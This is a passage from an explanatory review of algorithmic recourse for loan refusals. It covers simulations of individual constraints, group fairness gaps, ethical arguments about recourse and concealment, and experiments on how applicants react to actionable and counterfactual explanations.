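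cost for person u = Σ wᵤᵢ × cost of the change to feature i

where wᵤᵢ is larger for features that person u finds harder to change.

The researchers generated the answers to these questions at random rather than collecting them from applicants. They did this mainly for a partly artificial loan dataset with seven features, of which income, savings, loan amount and loan duration were changeable in principle. They then reduced the number of these features that each simulated person could change from four to one, choosing the features at random.

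Two methods produce the advice. The first, called the oracle, uses the true causal equations and searches a grid of possible changes. The second is a neural network called iCARMA, which is much faster. Validity is the share of people whose advice leads to approval. Plausibility is the share whose new profile is at least as common in the data as their old one, a rough test of whether real people have such profiles. The oracle is limited to plausible profiles, so its plausibility is always 100%.

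| Features each person can change | Oracle: validity | iCARMA: validity | iCARMA: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When people could change only one feature, the oracle found plausible advice that worked for fewer than a quarter of them. The neural network still found a successful change for most people, but about three quarters of the resulting profiles were less common in the data than the original ones. The oracle's results are partly due to its plausibility requirement. Validity was higher without that requirement, though it still fell as people could change fewer features.

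The average cost of successful advice hardly rose, from 0.057 to 0.077 for the oracle, but this average leaves out everyone without workable advice.

Soft constraints had milder effects. When people ranked all four features and excluded none, validity hardly changed. The share of people for whom the neural network recommended changing their hardest feature fell from 85% to between 3% and 4%, depending on how steeply the weights rose with difficulty, but plausibility also fell, from 89% to between 53% and 63%. The oracle still recommended changing the hardest feature for at least 39% of people. Some people may rank a feature as hardest because they cannot change it at all, so they need a way to rule it out completely.

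### Differences between groups that a shared list hides

The researchers then tested whether individual limits could reveal unfairness. They randomly assigned each simulated person a race, which had no effect on any other feature or on the prediction. Each person could change only two features. People with a "privileged" profile were more likely to be able to change income and savings, and the others were more likely to be able to change the loan's amount and duration.

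In the baseline, where everyone could change all four features, women needed more demanding changes than men, and the feature values they ended up with were less plausible. These gaps grew when the researchers assigned the two profiles at random, and grew further when only the top quarter of earners received the privileged profile. When 90% of white people and 5% of non-white people received it, racial differences also appeared, and non-white women fared worst.

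The researchers chose these profiles for illustration, not to describe real groups. The differences by race follow from their assumptions, so they are not evidence that any lender discriminates. The example does show that people of different races may differ in what they can change, even if race has no influence on the classifier or the recorded features. An auditor who uses the same action set for everyone will miss this.

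The same advice can also take more effort for some people than for others. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that some students can pay for tutoring and several attempts at a test, while others lack the money and time. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) accounts for this by letting a person's circumstances affect both their initial score and the effort they put into improving it. It then compares how much effort advantaged and disadvantaged groups spend for each success over 20 rounds.

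### The ethical case for recourse

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argue that recourse is a fundamental good for anyone in a society where algorithms and bureaucracies make important decisions. They first point out that someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. Refusing the loan upsets the whole plan, and people who cannot count on overcoming such setbacks have little reason to plan far ahead. Many have almost no margin for error. The paper cites a Federal Reserve finding that 46% of American adults could not cover a $400 emergency expense without borrowing or selling something.

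They define recourse more broadly than the computer scientists do. A person has recourse if they could get unfavourable decisions reversed in a wide range of possible situations, and know that they could. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls goods of this kind robust. Friendship is an example, because a friend supports you now and would still support you if your luck changed. On this view, one successful reapplication is not enough for recourse.

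The paper also has an argument for people who agree with Kant that morality rests on human dignity. In this tradition, dignity involves choosing one's own goals and directing one's own life, and both depend on being able to plan. Someone who does not know what would change a decision cannot plan around it.

If this is right, then the invented lender fails A and C even if it explains their refusals perfectly.

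### Who carries the burden

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano acknowledge that disadvantaged people probably need recourse most often, yet "have the least bandwidth" to use it, in time, energy, money and social connections. Even when a lender offers everyone the same route to approval, the people least able to do the work can have the hardest work to do. Budde and colleagues add that people may then be blamed for failing to follow advice that was never feasible for them.

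In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object to recourse on different grounds. They imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old a loan mainly because of age. The bank could explain that someone five to ten years younger would have received the loan, or that the applicant would have received it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. The second explanation gives the applicant something to do, but it hides the most important reason for the refusal and makes the refusal look like the applicant's responsibility.

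Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this with a fire that spread through a block of flats because the developer had used flammable materials that breached safety regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountain walls. The tenants could act on this in their next home, but it would be an absurd answer to their question. They conclude that explanations should aim first at understanding, not recourse.

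The fire example is persuasive because the landlord clearly broke the rules. A lender that refuses someone who cannot afford the repayments may have done nothing wrong, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that the applicant is sometimes responsible. But an applicant who receives only the debt explanation cannot tell whether the lender did something wrong, just as the Finnish applicant could not have told from advice to move to a town.

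One reply is that a lender can give both the advice and the real reason, as it could with American refusal letters. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, had already proposed treating recourse as a recommendation instead of an explanation. On that view, a lender that gives advice about debt still has to give the reason for the refusal. König and colleagues likewise suggest showing people additional explanations they can use to contest a decision. Giving both answers the charge of concealment, provided the lender presents the real reason as prominently as the advice.

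Sullivan and Verreault-Julien would judge recommendations by the capability approach, an ethical theory concerned with what people are really able to do and be. By that standard, advice that a carer has no time to follow is poor, even if following it would change the classifier's decision.

However, giving applicants the real reason does not reduce the work they have to do. Budde and colleagues suggest combining recourse with social interventions, in which a government or another third party takes on part of the burden. They warn that people would then have a motive to exaggerate what they cannot do. Barocas and colleagues suggest considering a legal duty for lenders to give advice in the applicant's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. This could stop a lender from recommending whichever changes suit its own business, though it would not make the changes easier.

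### Taking the goal as given

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) calls research on recourse a major advance but argues that it starts too late. Recourse usually begins "once the target has already been fixed", whether that target is credit, a job or a university place. Ji would first ask how the person came to want that target, and whether they were able to question or revise it. In one example, a student chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also reducing the simple programming work that graduates used to start with. Advice on how to get admitted would not help the student decide whether to apply. Ji considers this most urgent for disadvantaged people, who would be hurt most by spending years on the wrong goal.

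Venkatasubramanian and Alfano partly answer Ji's objection. In their example, the loan is a means to something the person already wants, and dependable access to such means leaves people freer to choose their goals. The objection is therefore strongest when a system also influences people's goals, as a careers adviser does, and much weaker for a man who has decided to buy building materials and needs credit to pay for them.

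Many cases fall between actionable and unactionable. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance and learns that staying longer in their current job would get them a loan. Staying might still be the wrong choice for them. A lender could take such goals into account only by collecting details about applicants' health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices. Asking applicants only which features they can change is less intrusive, but the person who needs better insurance would still have to weigh the loan against the new job on their own.

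## Experiments on how applicants respond to actionable explanations

Software can check whether a change would get someone a loan, but it takes experiments with people to find out whether they welcome such advice, understand it or follow it. Researchers have run several, mostly with volunteers who imagine being refused. The experiments concern four different outcomes:

- rated actionability, meaning how much people think an explanation helps them to act;
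- perceived fairness, meaning how fairly they feel the decision-maker has treated them;
- understanding, meaning how well they can tell what the classifier would do in other cases;
- action taken, meaning what they do next.

An explanation can do well on one measure of actionability and badly on another. For example, a loan applicant might rate a rule about income as highly actionable, even though following it would not get them the loan.

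### Five letters refusing a home loan

In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera (2024) asked 138 people to imagine that they had applied to five banks for a loan to buy a house and that an AI system at each bank had refused them. The participants read the five refusal letters in random order and rated each one before reading the next. Just over half had applied for a bank loan in real life.

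All the letters listed the same data about the applicant: age, tenure, income and bank balance. They differed only in what followed the refusal:

- one gave no explanation;
- one gave the reason as insufficient bank balance;
- one gave the reason as insufficient monthly income;
- one advised that a monthly income 10% higher would improve the chance of approval in future;
- one advised that asking for a loan 10% smaller would improve it.

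Each of the two bare reasons is a reason list with one entry, but the word "insufficient" also shows that something was too low rather than too high, which American letters may leave out.

Participants answered on scales from 1 to 5. The questions on actionability included whether they would now know what to do differently next time. Others covered how attractive the bank was as a place to apply, whether the decision was fair, whether the explanation was reasonable ("informational justice") and whether the procedure was free of bias and the like ("procedural justice"). The paper's regression results imply these averages:

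| Measure | No explanation | Bare reason | Advice to earn more | Advice to borrow less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 1.71 | 3.12 | 3.55 | 3.94 |
| Attractiveness of the bank | 2.04 | 2.72 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| Fairness | 2.08 | 2.97 | 3.21 | 3.37 |
| Informational justice | 1.69 | 2.90 | 3.29 | 3.35 |
| Procedural justice | 2.42 | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.18 |

People preferred any explanation to none, and advice to a bare reason, on all five measures. Most of the improvement came from giving a reason. A bare reason raised the fairness rating by 0.89, and advice raised it by only about another 0.3. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) likewise found, across 4,250 participants and three kinds of decision, that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer.

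Langer and Valera expected people to respond best to the advice that was easiest to follow. Participants rated advice to borrow less as more actionable than advice to earn more, but they found the bank less attractive when it suggested borrowing less. In hindsight, Langer and Valera think this makes sense, because people have a reason for the amount they request, and a bank that tells them to ask for less may not sound like a good place to borrow. Ratings of fairness and both measures of justice did not differ significantly between the two kinds of advice.

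Unlike changing most actionable features, such as income, changing the loan amount also changes what the applicant gets. Someone who borrows 10% less may no longer be able to buy the house they wanted. The woman in the German credit data who would have had to cut her request by almost 90% had recourse by the formal definition, but she probably wouldn't have wanted a loan that small.

Langer and Valera cite an earlier experiment by Singh and others, in which participants thought it impolite to tell applicants to increase their income by changing jobs.

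### What the five letters leave open

One of the two bare reasons should have been the loan amount, but participants mistakenly saw an old version of that letter, which gave the bank balance instead. Income was therefore the only feature that appeared both as a reason and as advice. Langer and Valera had planned to test whether advice improves on a bare reason more when the feature is easier to change, but the error made this impossible. It also complicates their main comparison. The reasons were about bank balance and income, while the advice was about income and the loan amount, so some of the difference may be due to the features rather than the advice.

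The letters with advice also contained more information, since they gave an amount. Langer and Valera acknowledge that people may have liked them because they seemed to reveal more about how the system worked. Following the advice would give only a "higher chance" of approval, so neither letter would pass the strict test of actionability. An applicant could follow it exactly and be refused again, which Langer and Valera expect would provoke a particularly bad reaction.

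The listed data included age, but no bank's letter gave age or any other immutable feature as the reason. The experiment therefore compared more and less actionable explanations, and did not test how people react to an explanation they can do nothing about.

This matters most for the fairness ratings. The Finnish applicant would probably have given a low rating to an explanation that revealed the discrimination, and perhaps a higher one to advice that hid it. A high rating is therefore desirable only if the decision was fair. A lender that chose its letters by how fair applicants found them could end up with the ones that best conceal unfair treatment.

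In a 2021 workshop paper, *What If (and How ...)?*, Kirfel and Liefgreen concluded that actionability shapes how people perceive counterfactual explanations. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that the explanations in that study were not based on the participants' own data. People may judge advice to an imaginary applicant differently from advice that would disrupt their own lives.

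### Small and large changes in a car-loan experiment

Tominaga and colleagues tested an assumption behind most recourse software, that people prefer the smallest change that works. They recruited 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. The participants imagined applying for one and submitted their own details, such as education, job position and working hours. Two weeks later they learned that an AI system had refused them, and received five plans for getting approved.

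The researchers measured the size of each plan in two ways. Let δᵢ be the change to feature i. For a feature with categories, such as type of housing, δᵢ is 1 if it changes and 0 if not. For other features, it is the change as a share of the feature's range. Then

sparsity = number of features with δᵢ ≠ 0

proximity = Σ δᵢ

Both measures are higher for larger changes, despite their names. For each plan, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out to get the loan. Tominaga and colleagues discarded 72 ratings of plans that required something the participant could not change, leaving 1,738.

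The size of a plan had no detectable effect on whether people accepted it as an explanation. People were most willing to act on the smallest plans. Their willingness fell as plans grew, but levelled off beyond a certain size, and they were almost as willing to act on a plan with ten changes as on one with eight.

Some of the participants' comments help explain the difference between the two ratings. One person, whose plan was to telework for two to four hours a day instead of less than two, gave it the lowest possible rating as an explanation because the two profiles were almost the same. Another, whose plan required ten changes, including rising from ordinary employee to company president, gave it the highest rating as an explanation, commenting that the careers were too different. The large gap between the profiles made the refusal easier to accept but the plan unrealistic. This fits Sullivan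 and Verreault-Julien's proposal to treat recourse as a recommendation, separate from the explanation of the decision.

The sceptical participants had good reason to doubt the plans, however, because none of the 16 features in them affected the lender's decision. The imaginary lender refused any loan above a quarter of the applicant's annual income, and everyone had applied for a third. To write a plan, the researchers picked someone from a pool of 4,057 people whose income would have been high enough, left out the income, and presented that person's other differences from the applicant as changes to make. Applicants could have got a loan by asking for 25% less, but not by teleworking for longer. The study therefore shows that people can find small changes unconvincing when the changes are irrelevant to the decision. They might respond differently to a small change that was enough to get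 them the loan.

The results on willingness to act are less affected, because people can judge how hard a plan would be even if it would not work. One participant, who needed only to work longer hours, would have done it "in a heartbeat". Another, who needed more years of service with their employer, rated the plan six out of seven and commented that they only had to wait a little. That person evidently saw waiting as something they could do, which supports Karimi and colleagues' decision to count it as an action. But all of these ratings reflect intentions, since participants did not have to carry out the plans.

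Tominaga and colleagues also found that individuals differed considerably in how they rated plans, so a single measure of difficulty is unlikely to suit everyone. *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (2024) reports a test of one remedy, letting people who played refused loan applicants adjust the advice. They could rule out changes, limit the size of changes, and weight each feature by how hard it was to change. They preferred stating what they could not change, which they found less demanding and easier to understand than setting weights. They also used the program to explore what else might work. These results are encouraging for proposals to ask applicants about their individual constraints, at least if the questions are simple.

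### Understanding an explanation

An applicant who understands a classifier can judge the effect of changes that the lender never mentioned. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether people understand more from a counterfactual explanation if it gives ranges instead of exact values. For example, the explanation might give the required income as $1,000 to $1,500 instead of $1,000.

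The classifier was a random forest that approved or refused loans based on the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, and the amount and term of the loan. Each of the 252 participants saw explanations in one of six formats, which gave either exact values or ranges and presented them as numbers, sentences or a picture. The participants then answered 12 questions testing their understanding and rated how well they thought they understood the system.

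People who saw ranges understood more, felt that they understood more, and were more confident in their answers. The style of presentation affected how quickly people answered but not how well they understood. Ranges help applicants because people seldom make exactly the change an explanation describes. If the invented lender tells B that an income of 40,000 and 2 open loans would be enough, B cannot be sure that 43,000 and 1 loan would be, but B can be sure if the lender says "at least 40,000 and at most 2".

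A range is useful only if every profile inside it leads to approval. VanNostrand and colleagues used software that guarantees this. The counterfactual rules from LORE also give ranges, but without that guarantee.

In this experiment, people who thought they understood the system usually did. That is important for recourse, because people who are confident but wrong may put a lot of work into the wrong change. Other experiments are less reassuring:

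- *Features of Explainability* (2022) reports on 127 people who tried to predict a system's decisions about drink-driving. Counterfactual explanations helped them more than no explanation, but no more than explanations that gave a cause, although people were more satisfied with the counterfactuals.
- Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, compared forms of counterfactual explanation in a laboratory with 64 people. The forms differed in how well people felt they understood, but not in how well they did understand.

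The wording of an explanation may matter more when people have to make a decision themselves. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four experiments with 731 people, on alcohol and driving and on chemical safety. The experiments compared counterfactual explanations, of the form "if you had asked for a lower amount, your application would have been approved", with causal ones, such as "because you asked for a high amount, it was not". People made more accurate decisions of their own after counterfactual explanations.

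In experiments with 364 people, Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, found that counterfactual explanations made participants more likely to believe that the features cause the outcome in the real world. This belief can be false, because most classifiers learn only which features tend to go with which outcomes. An applicant who understands the classifier perfectly may still wrongly conclude that borrowing money to raise their savings would make them better able to repay.

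An explanation that helps people contest a decision by revealing one kind of mistake may hide another. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested this with credit decisions that contained deliberate errors. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that an explanation focused on data was the most effective on average. It helped people challenge faulty logic, such as a failure to use relevant information about the consumer, but made them worse at noticing that the information itself was wrong. If a lender had confused an applicant with somebody else, that kind of explanation might have made the error harder to see.

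### Planning a second application

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, came closer to measuring action by having people use explanations to plan a new application. Participants played career counsellors to students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills. The counsellor could choose up to four courses over the next three semesters, and each course added one star to a skill. The explanation was either a counterfactual, which gave the number of stars a successful applicant would have in each skill, or a ranked list of the three most important skills.

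The students urgently needed the income, so the counsellors had to get them accepted in as few semesters as possible. The classifier and the explanation software did not take the timetable into account. In half the cases, the courses in the counterfactual were available within two semesters. In the other half, they took three semesters, although another combination that would have got the student accepted took only two. The timetable represents anything in an applicant's life that the lender does not know about, such as caring for a child.

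This experiment had 100 participants. The researchers then ran two more experiments, with 100 and 102 participants, to see whether another explanation would improve on the reason list. One used a bar chart of each skill's importance, and the other used two counterfactuals side by side. The table counts semesters only for students who were accepted, so the average can range from 2 (best) to 3 (worst).

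| Experiment | Explanation | Accepted | Semesters, timetable suits the advice | Semesters, timetable does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

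A single counterfactual did not lead to significantly more acceptances than a reason list, even though anyone who followed the counterfactual exactly would have succeeded. When the timetable did not suit the counterfactual, students needed almost half a semester longer on average. Most counsellors who were given a counterfactual followed it. Those with a reason list paid more attention to time, for example by skipping the most important skill and choosing courses in the next most important one.

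Showing people two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate well above that of the reason list, but their students took just as long when neither counterfactual suited the timetable. The third experiment also included cases in which one of the two could be completed in two semesters. Most people chose that one, and their students needed 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 for the reason list. This supports giving applicants several options, as a flipset does, since a longer list is more likely to include one that suits them.

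In each experiment, about three quarters of the participants preferred the alternative to the reason list. They liked that the counterfactuals were specific and made it easier to choose courses. Reason lists led to the fastest plans when the timetable got in the way, but if Upadhyay and colleagues had only asked for opinions, they would have concluded that reason lists were the worst explanations.

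These results give reason for caution about counterfactuals, but they do not show that the reason lists in American refusal letters work well. The task was unusually well suited to reason lists, because every listed skill was actionable, more stars were always better, and every course added the same amount. A borrower whose letter lists "utilisation" or "age of automobile" has none of these advantages, and might have a fixed prediction. The fastest plan is also not always the best one. In the third experiment, more than a quarter of the applications planned with a reason list failed, compared with about an eighth of those planned with two counterfactuals, so someone who can apply only once may reasonably accept a longer wait for a better chance.

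### What researchers have yet to measure

The counsellors in these experiments made real choices, but the students were invented and the bonus was at most ten cents a case. Other researchers have collected only opinions. Singh and colleagues began developing their actionability questionnaire by showing people pairs of explanations and asking which was more actionable. They left the word undefined because a definition would have steered participants towards the researchers' own view. They did not test which explanations people use to change an outcome in realistic situations, arguing that such a test is difficult and worth doing only with a tool that has already shown promise.

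That is a sensible order of work, but a questionnaire based on opinions cannot replace a check of the classifier. The main experiments cover the four outcomes as follows:

| Study | Rated actionability | Perceived fairness | Understanding | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and Valera | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tominaga and colleagues | Willingness to act | No | No | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
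| VanNostrand and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Preference between explanations | No | No | Plans for invented students |

The anchors study by Ribeiro and colleagues also tested understanding, because its students predicted a model's output without trying to change it. Games provide some evidence on behaviour. The researcher Ulrike Kuhl described one in AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI* (2023). Players looked for a good diet for a pack of creatures, and different groups learned which choices would have given a better result, a worse one, or both. Players act on this advice repeatedly, so researchers can see whether it helps. But an applicant may need years to earn 10% more, while a player can change a diet in a few seconds.

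None of these experiments followed real applicants from a refusal to a second application. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) called for research on what people do after an explanation and how it affects them, but the experiments from 2025 and 2026 still used artificial tasks. Langer and Valera suspect that actionable explanations matter more to people who have really been refused. But the effect on behaviour could be weaker than in the experiments, because real applicants have jobs, families and rent to pay, and some will never apply again.

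A lender could test how applicants respond to explanations by sending refused applicants one of two lawful letters at random, then recording who reapplies, what they have changed, and whether they get the loan and repay it. It would also have to contact those who do not reapply, because its own records would not show what they did instead. An applicant who cannot change the prediction, gives up at once and borrows elsewhere may be better off than one who spends two years following advice that could never have worked.
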